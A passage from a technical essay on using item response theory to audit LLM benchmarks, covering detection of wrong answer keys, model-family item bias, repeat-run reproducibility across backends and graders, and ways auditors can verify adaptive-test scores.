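Truong and colleagues use correlations to find suspect questions. If every question becomes easier as ability rises, models that get one question right should also do better than the rest on any other question. A question that correlates negatively with the other questions, or with the total score, breaks this pattern. On GSM8K, where human annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, three such statistics found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of how much the models disagree, though each of the three missed some. Across nine benchmarks, expert review confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

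The method assumes that the items measure one ability, and Truong and colleagues show that valid items can correlate negatively when this assumption fails. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations range from −0.67 to −0.77. This screen could therefore flag valid items in a bank that pooled refusal items with OR-Bench-Hard items.

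Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, test for a falling curve directly. They add an upper limit d to the 3PL:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

They fit each item twice, once with d = 1, which makes the probability of success rise towards one as ability increases, and once with d = 0, which makes it fall towards zero. An item is suspect if the falling curve fits better. To stop bad items from distorting the ability scale, they first estimate the models' abilities from items that agree with the overall ranking, then hold those abilities fixed.

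They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks with about 21,000 items and flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 then judged the answer keys after reading the reasoning of models on both sides. It found a wrong key in 95% of the 200 most suspect items. Of all the flagged items, 81% had a key that was wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. From those rates, I estimate that the screen flagged about 700 faulty items and missed about 550, so a bank that has passed it still contains many faulty items.

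A simpler screen ranks items by how often the ten strongest models miss them. It does nearly as well at the top of the list, where 91.5% of the first 200 items had wrong answer keys. Both methods need a reasonable number of models. The falling-curve test correctly flagged 98 of its top 100 items with all 114 models, but only 90 with 29 models and 71 with 7.

Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found three main causes. Some benchmarks label answers by a mechanical rule that can mark the worse answer as correct. Others contain errors copied from an older benchmark. For example, mistakes in GSM8K reappear in its multiple-choice version. Other items have no single best answer.

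The screen also raises false alarms on hard questions. It flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and other experts checked. Weak models guess on such items, while stronger ones choose the same tempting wrong option, so the curve falls even though the answer key is right. The models' answers alone aren't enough to distinguish this pattern from a wrong key, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to relabel it.

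Wrong answer keys can also help to detect leaks, because a model is unlikely to match many of them unless it was exposed to them or tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller. One reward model, which is trained to score other models' answers, matched 78% of the suspect keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel can't tell whether its training data contained the benchmark items or its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. A publisher could keep some confirmed wrong keys as an unscored check for leaks.

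### Faults that the test avoids and faults that it seeks

Maximum-information selection avoids items with low discrimination, because information grows with the square of a. Hofmann and colleagues checked how well this keeps out mislabelled items using MMLU-Redux, a project that looked for label errors in MMLU. A Fluid Benchmarking test of 100 items contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, or about one in every hundred tests, compared with 0.75 in a random sample of 100 items.

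This is strong evidence for the range of models it covers, which were training checkpoints of six open models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. The result may not hold for a model stronger than every model in the calibration cohort. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model got right all receive the same maximum difficulty, and that a test of a stronger model soon reaches them. Items with wrong keys collect in this group. Land and Bikel had 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the key, which they regard as a sign of error. They left these items out of their fit, but a bank calibrated with priors would keep them as its hardest questions.

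Wrong answer keys lower scores by the same arithmetic that makes leaks raise them. If 20% of the items at the top of the bank have wrong keys, and a model that knows the answers is always marked wrong on them, its score settles 0.51 below its true ability. If half of the top items have wrong keys, no model can score 50% on those items, so even a perfect one drops back to easier items. Someone should therefore read any item that no calibration model solved before adding it to the bank.

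Negative discriminations also need attention. An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, so an item with a = −1.5 appears as informative as one with a = 1.5, but a wrong answer to it raises the model's score. That can be statistically correct if the answer key is wrong, but no publisher could defend it to a developer. Fluid Benchmarking avoids the problem by requiring every discrimination to be above zero.

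The first version of the ATLAS paper reported negative discriminations for 3.2% to 5.7% of items, depending on the benchmark, and attributed them to annotation errors. Such errors may not explain all of the negative values, because Li and colleagues had already dropped items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. Stronger models should normally be more likely to answer the remaining items correctly, so some of the negative values may come from an unstable 3PL fit.

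Selecting items by information may favour items that suit one model family, as well as items whose discrimination is overestimated. If most of the strongest models in the cohort belong to one family, an item that suits this family separates strong models from weak ones and gets a high discrimination.

A marking fault that affects the whole bank may not show up in any of these statistics. On AdvBench, a program detects refusals by searching for set phrases. If a family of models uses different wording to refuse, the program can mark it wrong on many items. Its results are then consistent across items, so the family just seems less safe. Finding such a fault requires reading the models' answers as well as the questions.

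### Items that favour a model family

Differential item functioning (DIF) means an item is harder for one group of models than for another group of equal ability. An item that is easier for one family of models raises that family's scores by the difference in difficulty times the item's share of the test's information. For example, if eight of 40 equally informative items are each 1.0 easier for one family, they raise its scores by 0.2.

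For each item, a basic check averages u − P, the actual answer minus the predicted chance, over the models in one family. The average should be close to zero. With 30 models and a predicted chance of 50%, its standard error is 0.09, so only a difference of at least about 18 percentage points stands out. Checking 1,000 items for five families requires 5,000 comparisons, and about 250 would cross the usual 5% threshold by luck.

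There are also fewer independent models than the total count suggests. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, found that about 98% of 4,272 models with MMLU results were community variants, mostly built on a few base models. A difference estimated from a family of 500 such variants can look very precise even though it comes from one shared ancestor.

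Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how DIF affects rankings. They compared Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks and split the models into two halves, so that no uploader's models appeared in both. After adjusting for several abilities at once, they used one half to select the 50% of items with the least family DIF within each topic and difficulty band. They weighted these items to preserve the original mix and rescored the models in the other half. For comparison, they did the same with 1,000 random selections of equal size.

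The table shows how often the order reversed for two models of different families whose full scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Reversed, low-DIF items | Reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

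Random ordering would reverse 50% of the pairs, so on MMLU-Pro the original order of a near-tied pair barely predicted its order on low-DIF items. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed, so the overall rankings barely changed. On WinoGrande, using low-DIF items reversed no more pairs than using randomly chosen items.

Family differences explain only part of the effect. Near-tied models of the same family also reversed order more often than with random items, by about 10 percentage points on the four affected benchmarks. The excess for different families was 7 to 18 points larger. The size of the effect also depends on the method of adjusting for ability, and another method reduced the excess from 17–29 points to 8–23. No family gained on every benchmark.

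Zheng and Yang gave every model the same items. In an adaptive test, two models with similar scores get different items, so family effects can change their order even if nobody changes the bank. Such a test can't resolve a gap of one percentage point, given that ATLAS's converted percentages were off by 2 to 5 points on average. But among all pairs up to five points apart, including the near ties, the share of pairs that reversed was still 5 to 19 percentage points higher with low-DIF items than with random items on the four affected benchmarks.

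DIF is a poor reason to delete an item, because a model family may really be better at the skill the item tests. Zheng and Yang say that their results do not justify removing items. Reading an item may not show why it has high DIF. When two language models labelled 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls for features of their content, no feature reliably distinguished the two groups.

Translation causes larger shifts. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares translated items with their English versions and finds significant DIF in 48.3% of items on MGSM, a multilingual set of maths problems, and in 31.8% on MMLU. The average change in difficulty was 1.14 on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Even if changes as large as those on MGSM were random and cancelled on average, they would add an error of roughly 0.2 to a 40-item score, so a translated bank needs its own calibration.

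### Withdrawing an item and rescoring

A publisher can deal with suspect items as follows.

1. Screen the calibration answers for items that strong models miss, low or negative correlations with the total score, pairs with correlated residuals, and differences between families. Compare older and newer models to find leaks. Add every item that all models failed.
2. Have people read the flagged items, the keys and several models' full answers. A language model can do a first pass, as in Truong and colleagues' study, but a person should confirm each fault. Reviewers should not know which models would gain.
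3. Correct the key if the right answer is beyond dispute, and withdraw the item if it isn't or if the item has leaked. Keep an item whose only flag is DIF, but mark it as suspect.
4. Find every model that received a changed item and rescore it. If a withdrawal pushes a standard error above the test's target, give that model more items.
5. Publish each score with and without the suspect items, along with the number of suspect items that the model received.

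Correcting a wrong answer key is better than withdrawing the item when the evidence allows it. Suppose Model B correctly answered its items of difficulty 1 and 2, but the marker wrongly rejected the second answer. B's estimated ability is 0.57 with the wrong mark, 0.90 if the publisher withdraws the item, and 1.75 if the publisher corrects the mark. Withdrawal also raises the standard error from the original 1.04 to 1.27. If the calibration also used the wrong key, the item needs new parameters, because the old curve describes agreement with the wrong answer. The publisher can correct the mark and estimate new parameters only if it kept the models' answers as well as the marks.

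After a correction, the model's answers to the later items in an affected test are still valid evidence. But the test chose those items using a wrong mark, so they may be too easy or too hard for the model and give less information than they should.

Appeals need the same treatment as the publisher's own screening. A developer who sees its model's test will challenge the items the model failed, and successful challenges can only raise the model's score. The publisher should therefore also review the items the model got right, and apply every correction to all the models that received the item.

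## Repeating the test on the same model

After correcting its item bank, a publisher may rerun the test on a model that already has a score. The new score will rarely match the old one exactly. Whether the difference is a problem depends on what the publisher repeated.

- **Does the same log of answers give the same score?** It should, to the last digit, because scoring is arithmetic on fixed item parameters. A mismatch means that the parameters, the estimation method or the software changed.
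- **Does the same model get the same items again?** It often won't, and it doesn't need to.
- **Does a fresh run give a score within the stated error?** This is what a reader of the score cares about.

### How one changed answer changes the test

In the earlier example of the adaptive loop, where every item had a discrimination of 1, the first answer moved the estimate to 0.40 if right and −0.40 if wrong. If a model gets the first item right in one run and wrong in another, the two runs may share few items after that.

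The estimates still tend to converge. The run that began with a wrong answer continues with easier items, so the model gets more of them right and the estimate rises. For a model near the middle of the scale, the average gap between the estimates after n items is about 4/(n + 4).

| Items given | Average gap caused by the first answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
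| 20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

One changed answer would shift the score by the same amount on a fixed form of well-matched items. The different path therefore adds scatter but no bias on average. Suppose the model's answer to the first item changes between runs but would never change on any other item. Two runs of a 40-item fixed form would then differ by about 0.09. Two adaptive runs that share only the first item would typically differ by about 0.4, because each contains a different sample of items.

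The fixed form is no more accurate, because its score also depends on which 40 items it contains. Rerunning it can't show the error from that choice, since the items stay the same. A publisher who gets the same score again has learned little about its margin of error. The same is true of an adaptive test that happens to repeat its items.

Evidence from human testing also suggests that changing a few answers usually has little effect on the ability estimate. In *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright let 220 students revise their answers at the end of an adaptive test. Ability estimates before and after the revisions correlated at 0.98. However, the students had already received all their items, so the revisions could not change which items they received.

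### Early mistakes by strong test-takers

Convergence is less reliable for strong test-takers. In *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, Rulison and Loken (2009) showed that early mistakes can make a test considerably underestimate high-ability students, even when it has 45 items. Early lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias.

The 3PL formula explains the asymmetry because it allows for guessing but not for slips. Take an item with a = 1 and a guessing floor of 0.25. Missing such an item four units below the model's ability lowers the estimate with a weight of 0.98, while a lucky right answer four units above its ability raises the estimate with a weight of only 0.05. A right answer to an item at the model's own level has a weight of 0.30, so it takes more than three such answers to offset one slip.

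An adaptive test usually starts with items of average difficulty, which are easy for a strong model. A strong language model can still miss one because its output reached the length limit or the marking code couldn't read it. Rulison and Loken describe a warning sign of this problem, in which the ability estimate drops early and then rises until the test ends. This pattern suggests the true ability is higher than the final score.

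One remedy is the upper limit d that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys. Setting d to 0.98 allows even the strongest model to miss 2% of easy items and cuts the weight of the slip above from 0.98 to 0.39. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, Rulison and Loken combined such a limit with a less informative prior. Bias and overall error both fell for strong students who had missed the first two items.

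The opening items alone don't determine the score, however. *Guess Again* (2011), a study by the organisation that runs the GMAT, used data from a live adaptive exam to simulate strings of correct answers at different points. Their effect depended on their length and position, the exam section and the test-taker's ability. This is compatible with Rulison and Loken's finding that lucky starts do less damage than bad ones.

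Scoring problems have also affected a live exam, the GRE. In 2000, ETS, which runs it, found a flaw in the scores from the adaptive version. Five years earlier, Durso and colleagues had found that version's verbal and quantitative scores comparable with those from a fixed form. Such a study can show that two versions agree for most people and still miss a fault that affects a few.

### Why a model's answers change

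A model's answers often vary between runs even at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes it choose its most probable next token every time. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) asked eight models to classify sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to any of several hosting providers. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within a single provider, so choosing one provider would not have removed it. On the team's own hardware, the same task was perfectly repeatable at temperature 0.

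Repeatable answers can still depend heavily on the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference backends, the programs that load a model and generate its text, with a standard reference implementation. They kept the model weights, prompts and hardware the same, set the temperature to 0, and ran every configuration with twelve random seeds. On GSM8K, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the Ollama backend, and neither score varied across the seeds.

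Repeat runs on one backend would therefore have all given the same score, 16.6 points away from the reference. If every GSM8K item had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, that gap would be about 0.8 in ability, or eight times ATLAS's strictest target for the standard error.

Much of the gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt and penalised repeated words. Removing the token raised the model's score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. These effects overlap, so they don't add up to the total gap. Such faults are easy to correct once known. Smaller differences remain because backends round and order their calculations differently. Turning off one caching feature in Ollama changed the same model's score on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points. The backend differences persisted at a temperature of 0.7 and on another type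 of graphics card.

Scores can still vary between runs when a model runs on one's own hardware. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 Thinking 30B's score had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across twelve seeds with the vLLM backend, even at temperature 0.

The grader can affect repeatability as much as the model does. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the same model endpoints on the same items more than once. With a stable classifier as the grader, the median endpoint's results changed between runs on 2.8% of items. With a grader that applies a threshold to the similarity between an answer's text and reference answers, they changed on 25%. At the lower rate, a 40-item test has a 68% chance of at least one changed result, and a 25% chance of at least one in the first ten items. The real chances are probably higher, because an adaptive test picks items that the model has close to a 50% chance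 of passing.

One endpoint also changed over time. Its answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the roughly 2% expected from ordinary repetition. Two runs on the same afternoon would not have revealed this change.

Prompt format can have an even larger effect. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* that Llama 3 70B scores 78.7% on MMLU when the prompt lists the answer options and 60.6% when the options are scored as possible completions. A publisher can keep the prompt format used in calibration or measure the effect of changing it. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes PromptEval, which fits parameters for both prompts and items and estimates a model's range of scores over many templates.

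| Source of variation | How to hold it fixed | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Use the calibration's setting | Temperature, seed and length limit |
| Inference backend | Use one version and set its defaults explicitly | Version, numerical precision, hardware and exact prompt tokens |
| Provider | Choose one and turn off automatic switching | Provider, model identifier and date of each request |
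| Prompt format | Use the calibration's template | Full text of each prompt |
| Grader | Use one version | Version, full answers and marks |
| Starting item | Use the same one | Item identifier |
| Randomised selection | Reuse the random seed | Seed and candidate items at each step |
| Stopping rule | Use the same target and limits | Test length and reason for stopping |

### How many items two runs share

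Fluid Benchmarking chooses items without any randomness, so a second run is identical to the first if the model's answers and their marks don't change.

ATLAS also starts with a fixed item, but its random draw from the top five can make later items differ between runs. If the ability estimate never moved, the draw would mostly change the order of the items. A 70-item test would have to take all its items from the 74 most informative ones, so any two runs would share at least 66. Runs diverge further because a different early item can lead to a different answer, which moves the estimate and changes which items rank highest.

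Li and colleagues report an overlap of 11% to 24% between the tests given to different models. Two runs of the same model should share more items, because they end near the same ability. Overlap also depends on the size of the bank. On a college chemistry bank of 77 items, every model received all 77 under ATLAS's strictest target, so the adaptive test became a fixed form. At the loosest target, the tests averaged 18 items and the overlap was 42%.

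Shared items make two runs agree more closely than their standard errors suggest. If a model answers shared items the same way each time and a fraction s of the items is shared, the standard deviation of the difference between two scores is about

SE × √(2(1 − s))

If each run's score has a standard error of 0.1, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.14 when they share no items and 0.06 when they share 80% of them. Close agreement between runs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much their items overlap.

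### The dispute over variance

Researchers disagree about whether IRT makes scores more stable or less stable. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion parameters that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They scored 21 checkpoints of each model on full benchmarks and on the 100 items that tinyBenchmarks selects with IRT. The ten models' scores varied far more on the short tests than on the full benchmarks, and Madaan and colleagues wrote of a "false promise" of IRT for language models.

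The table gives the standard deviation across seeds in percentage points. The last column estimates the effect of test length alone by multiplying the full-benchmark figure by √(N/100), where N is the number of items in the full benchmark. This assumes that changing the seed affects each item independently.

| Benchmark | Full benchmark | 100 chosen items | 100 items with IRT correction | Expected from length alone |
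|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 2.1 |

Most of the increase is about what any 100-item test would produce, so the table doesn't show that IRT itself adds noise. The practical warning still stands, because across 70 models the short tests reversed up to 12% of pairwise comparisons, and reversals were more common among strong models.

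Hofmann and colleagues replied in a passage titled "The False False Promise of Item Response Theory". They measured how much a model's score moves from one training checkpoint to the next:

total variation = n/(n − 1) × (sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring checkpoints) / (absolute change from first to last)

Here n is the number of checkpoints. A curve that rises steadily scores close to 1, and a curve whose ups and downs add up to ten times its net rise scores about 10. With 100 items, the averages over six models and six benchmarks were as follows.

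| Method | Total variation |
|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | 30.5 |
| Random items, percentage correct | 19.8 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 17.8 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 6.1 |

By this measure, tinyBenchmarks is noisier than a random sample of the same size, which supports Madaan and colleagues' criticism of it. Scoring random items with IRT helps only slightly, and not at all with 500 items. Nearly all of Fluid Benchmarking's advantage comes from choosing items adaptively, so the criticism of tinyBenchmarks doesn't apply to adaptive tests.

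However, Hofmann and colleagues measure smoothness across checkpoints, which are different models, rather than agreement between repeated runs on the same model. Neighbouring checkpoints answer many items alike and, under Fluid Benchmarking, start with the same item, so they probably get similar sequences of items and share errors. A curve can therefore be smooth even if its scores are too high or too low for long stretches. A model's ability can also rise and fall during training, which raises total variation even if every score is exact. The measure doesn't compare models trained with different seeds, where Madaan and colleagues found the largest increases.

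To test agreement, someone would need to score the same checkpoint several times with different items.

### What split-half correlations test

Li and colleagues come closer to such a test with the split-half correlations mentioned earlier. Averaged over ten random splits, the correlations for rankings by ability were between 0.977 (ARC) and 0.996 (HellaSwag).

These figures show that the ranking depends little on which half of the bank supplies the items. They don't cover adaptive runs, because each half is a random set of hundreds or thousands of items. Both halves also come from one stored set of answers, so the figures don't include any variation in a model's answers from one run to the next.

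Estimates can also have errors that matter even when their rank correlation is high. On WinoGrande, the correlation was 0.981. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, this implies a random error of about 0.13 in each half-bank estimate, even though each half has about 520 items. ATLAS states an error of 0.1 after an average of 70 items. Adaptively chosen items are more informative, but a random half should contain about half of the most informative items plus hundreds of others, so this comparison is another sign that the stated error on WinoGrande is too small.

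The intraclass correlation (ICC), a common statistic for repeat runs, has the same weakness. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from stable differences between models. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, reports an ICC of 0.949 over 20 random draws of its items. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, this corresponds to an error of 0.23 per draw. If that standard deviation were 0.3 and the error stayed the same, the ICC would fall to 0.63. A publisher should therefore report the spread of repeated scores for the same model in ability units, and can add the ICC if readers expect it.

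### A repeat-run protocol

For each version of the item bank, ten models spread over the ability range should each take the test five times.

1. Rescore a saved log from every model and check that the published scores come out exactly.
2. Fix the item parameters, prompts, temperature, backend, provider, grader and stopping rule.
3. Divide the bank into five parts with similar difficulties and discriminations, and keep near-duplicates in the same part. Run the adaptive test once per model in each part, so that no two runs of a model share an item.
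4. For every run, subtract the model's average score over its five runs, divide by the stated standard error and square the result. Add up all 50 squares and divide by 40, which is ten models times four. Call the result R.
5. On a few models, change the backend, prompt format and grader one at a time. Report each shift separately, as Pape and colleagues recommend for backends, because repeat runs can't average it out.

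If the stated errors are right, R should be close to 1 and should exceed 1.39 only 5% of the time. Five runs of a single model would be a much weaker check, because the 5% threshold would rise to 2.37. At 70 items per run, the 50 runs take 3,500 answers, about as many as testing three or four models on the full WinoGrande bank. If the bank is so small that its parts may run out of informative items before the test reaches its target, two parts are better than five.

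Disagreement should stop publication in these cases:

- A saved log gives a different score. Nothing should go out until someone has found the cause.
- R is above 1.39. The publisher should multiply the stated standard errors by √R first, and should check whether the excess comes mainly from weak or strong models.
- One model's five scores span more than 4.6 standard errors. This happens by chance about 1% of the time, so that model's score should wait until someone has read its logs and looked for early slips.
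- A change of backend, prompt format or grader moves a score by more than its 95% margin. The score can then appear only with that setting named, and not beside scores obtained with other settings.

Each model tested later needs at least two runs that share no items. If both scores have a standard error of 0.1, they should differ by more than 0.28 only 5% of the time, so a difference that large calls for two more runs. For a model behind an API, the two runs should be some weeks apart, because the provider may change the system without notice.

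The published score should use every valid run, not just the best one. The simplest method is to pool all the answers and estimate the ability once. Five runs cut the random error by 55% if they share no items, but by only about 23% if they share half their items. Repeating the test doesn't reduce calibration errors, which can shift every run in the same direction without making the runs disagree.

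## Verifying a score that someone else reports

A publisher can run all the checks described so far because it has the item bank, the model's answers and the settings. A reader usually gets only the score and a margin of error. An auditor can ask the publisher for its files and use them to repeat the work on the reader's behalf.

The audit has five steps, and each one demands more than the last.

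| Step | Files needed | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recompute the ability | Item identifiers, marks, item parameters, formula, prior, estimator | Arithmetic errors, the wrong parameter file, answers left out of the score |
| 2. Replay the item selection | Item order, parameters of the whole bank, selection rule, starting item, seed, stopping rule | Hand-picked items, altered marks, a test that stopped too early or too late |
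| 3. Regrade the outputs | Prompts, full outputs, answer keys, grader and its version | Wrong marks, empty or cut-off outputs, a lenient grader |
| 4. Refit the item bank | The calibration cohort's answers, list of models, priors, software settings, linking constants | Edited or badly estimated item parameters |
| 5. Rerun the model | Access to the model, question texts, all run settings | Invented outputs, a different model |

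The files for the first three steps make up the audit record of a single test. Saving them during the run takes almost no effort, but a publisher that didn't may be unable to reconstruct them later.

### Recomputing the score and replaying the test

An auditor can recompute the ability in seconds, and the result should match the published score exactly. The record has to name the estimator, because different estimators give different scores for the same answers. Model B's four answers gave 1.75 under one estimator and 0.82 under another. If the estimator isn't named, an auditor can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a mistake or from a different method. Li and colleagues score ATLAS's adaptive tests with the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate, which averages all possible abilities, weighted by how probable each one is given the prior and the answers. They score the full bank with a version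 of maximum likelihood that corrects for bias.

To replay the test, the auditor runs the selection rule on the logged answers and compares its choice at each step with the next item in the log. This can expose changed marks as well as hand-picked items. In the first section's example, a right answer to the first item led to a second item of difficulty 0.40, and a wrong answer led to one of difficulty −0.40. If the log has a right answer followed by an item of difficulty −0.40, somebody probably changed the mark after the test. If the rule has no randomness, only the last mark can't be checked against a later item, and changing it moves a 40-item score by about 0.32 standard errors.

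To verify a test that selects items at random, an auditor needs the random seed. ATLAS draws each item from the five most informative ones, so without the seed an auditor can confirm only that each logged item was one of the five. A publisher that had already run the model on the whole bank could pick, at each step, one of the five that the model had answered correctly. The seed and the version of the random-number generator determine which item should be drawn at each step, so the auditor can check that the log matches.

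A replay can also fail when the log is accurate. If two items have almost the same information, a rounding difference between two computers can change which one is selected. The publisher should therefore store the ability estimate and each candidate item's information value at every step, so that the auditor can tell whether a mismatch comes from a difference in the ninth decimal place or from a real departure from the selection rule.

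Neither step proves that a test took place, because a forger can invent the answers, run the selection rule on them, and produce a log that passes both.

### Regrading, refitting and rerunning

Regrading starts from the model's full outputs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared HELM's published results for three models with its own local reruns on fourteen benchmarks. On a synthetic reasoning benchmark, a Pythia model's published outputs were empty and had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers, which scored low but above zero. The empty outputs would have looked like ordinary failures in a log that contained only marks.

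If regrading changes a mark, the auditor should use the corrected mark for the score but keep the original mark for the replay, because the software used the original to choose the later items.

Refitting the bank rarely reproduces every parameter, so the useful comparison is between the tested model's scores under the old and new parameters. The auditor also needs the exact software settings. When Rivera and colleagues fitted the 2PL and more complex formulas without priors, the software reached its iteration limit on most of their eight safety benchmarks. On several of them, a four-parameter formula fitted worse than the 3PL, which is impossible if both fits have reached their best solution, because the 3PL is a special case of the four-parameter formula. A failed refit may therefore mean only that the software stopped too soon. With the calibration answers, the auditor can also run other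 checks, such as Land and Bikel's screen for wrong answer keys, which needs only each model's marks on each item.

A rerun can repeat the logged items or start a new adaptive test. Repeating the logged items detects invented outputs better. Suppose a forged 40-item log overstates a model's ability by 1.0, and every item has a = 1 and a difficulty equal to the claimed ability. The log will show about 20 right answers, but the model will get about 11 right on the rerun, give or take 3. If the log were genuine and the grader stable, only about one mark would change. In a new adaptive test of the same length, the overstatement would appear as a gap of only 2.2 standard errors.

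The auditor has to make sure the rerun uses the same items. When Batzner and colleagues reran one HELM benchmark with the same recipe as the published run, the two runs had no examples in common because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. Identifying items by a value computed from the question text, rather than by row number, avoids this problem.

### The best of several runs

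A reported score can mislead even when the log is real, the replay succeeds and the marks are right, because the publisher may have run the test several times and reported only the highest score. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each with a standard error of 0.3. The highest of five normally distributed errors averages 1.16 standard errors, so the highest score is about 0.35 too high on average.

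| Runs | Average inflation, standard error 0.3 | Average inflation, standard error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 27 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The last row comes from a real case cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). A lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer. The variants presumably differed in quality, so luck may not explain the whole lead. The table shows how much luck alone would add if all 27 had equal ability.

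(If the runs share 80% of their items and the model answers those the same way each time, the inflation from five runs falls from 0.35 to about 0.16.)

A single rerun seldom reveals that a publisher reported the best of five scores. The auditor's score will be 0.35 lower on average, but if each score has a standard error of 0.3, two scores reported without selection must differ by more than 0.83 to pass the usual 5% threshold. By my calculation, the gap after a best-of-five selection is that large only about 9% of the time. The selection is much easier to detect across all the models a publisher lists. If the auditor reruns 20 models once each, the average gap of 0.35 has a standard error of only 0.08.

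Registering a run in advance prevents most of this. Before testing, the publisher files the model version, the bank version, the run settings, the stopping rule, the number of runs and how it will combine them. It also states what counts as a failed run, because otherwise it could dismiss a low score as a technical problem. The registry then draws the seed. A lucky earlier run helps the publisher little, because the registered run will have different items and new random errors.

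This works less well for a test without randomness, such as Fluid Benchmarking, because a second run may repeat the first. For such a test, the registry could instead randomly choose which part of the question bank the test may use.

Registration has to be public, and a registered run without a result should stay visible. Otherwise a publisher can register five runs and show only one.

### Shared formats for item-level results

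Auditors also need records they can read without writing new software for every publisher. Every Eval Ever is a shared format for evaluation results and a public collection of them. By May 2026, the collection covered more than 22,000 models. Each run has one file for the overall result and, optionally, a second file with the prompt, output, reference answer and score for every item. One field records whether the model's developer, an independent party or the contributors ran the evaluation.

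Two of the collection's rules help against selective reporting. First, every run gets its own identifier, so repeated and conflicting runs stay separate. For example, the collection keeps both published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because they came from different evaluation programs. Second, nobody can alter a record once the collection accepts it, and corrections and retractions appear as such. But contributors choose which runs to submit, so the collection has no record of the runs they leave out.

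The collection also shows how much ordinary reports omit. Batzner and colleagues found 31 reporting formats. When each format is weighted equally, only 23% of results include the sampling temperature and only 27% include the platform that ran the model. For most of these scores, an auditor could complete only the first step or two, if any.

To verify a score from an adaptive test, an auditor also needs the item order, the item parameters, the prior and the selection seed. A publisher could store these in the format's free-form field for additional details, though fixed names for them would help auditors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should release item-level results as a normal part of publication, and offers a second format, OpenEval, with software that converts existing results.

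### Checking a test with secret questions

The first two audit steps work even when the questions are secret, because they need item identifiers and parameters but not the question text. Regrading does need the text. If the question bank is open, anyone can check it, but the questions may end up in training data. Keeping the bank closed reduces that risk but requires outsiders to trust whoever runs it.

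Using a closed bank can also leak its questions. Trask and colleagues point out that testing a commercial model through its API sends the questions to the developer in plain text. An adaptive test sends only a few dozen, but they are the most informative ones at that model's level, and the developer's next model will probably be asked many of them again.

An **independent custodian** can hold the questions, run the tests and deal with auditors. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark, and no model had processed these prompts before Trask and colleagues' test. Using a custodian needs little new technology, but it doesn't solve the API problem, and the custodian can leak questions or favour a customer.

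Under **delayed release**, the custodian retires some items on a schedule and publishes them with the models' outputs, so anyone can regrade the old tests. People find errors months late, and someone has to write, calibrate and link replacement items.

**Commitments.** A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short string, and any change to the file changes the string. If the custodian publishes hashes of its items, answer keys and parameters before testing, an auditor can later confirm that they are the originals. The custodian must add random characters to each item before hashing it, or outsiders could guess its text and check the guess against the hash. A Merkle tree combines all the hashes into one published value. The custodian can then prove that a question belongs to a bank of 1,045 by revealing at most 11 other hashes. This suits an adaptive test because the auditor may need to see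 only the 70 questions that one model received. Commitments take very little computation, but they can't show that the answer keys were right or that anyone ran the model.

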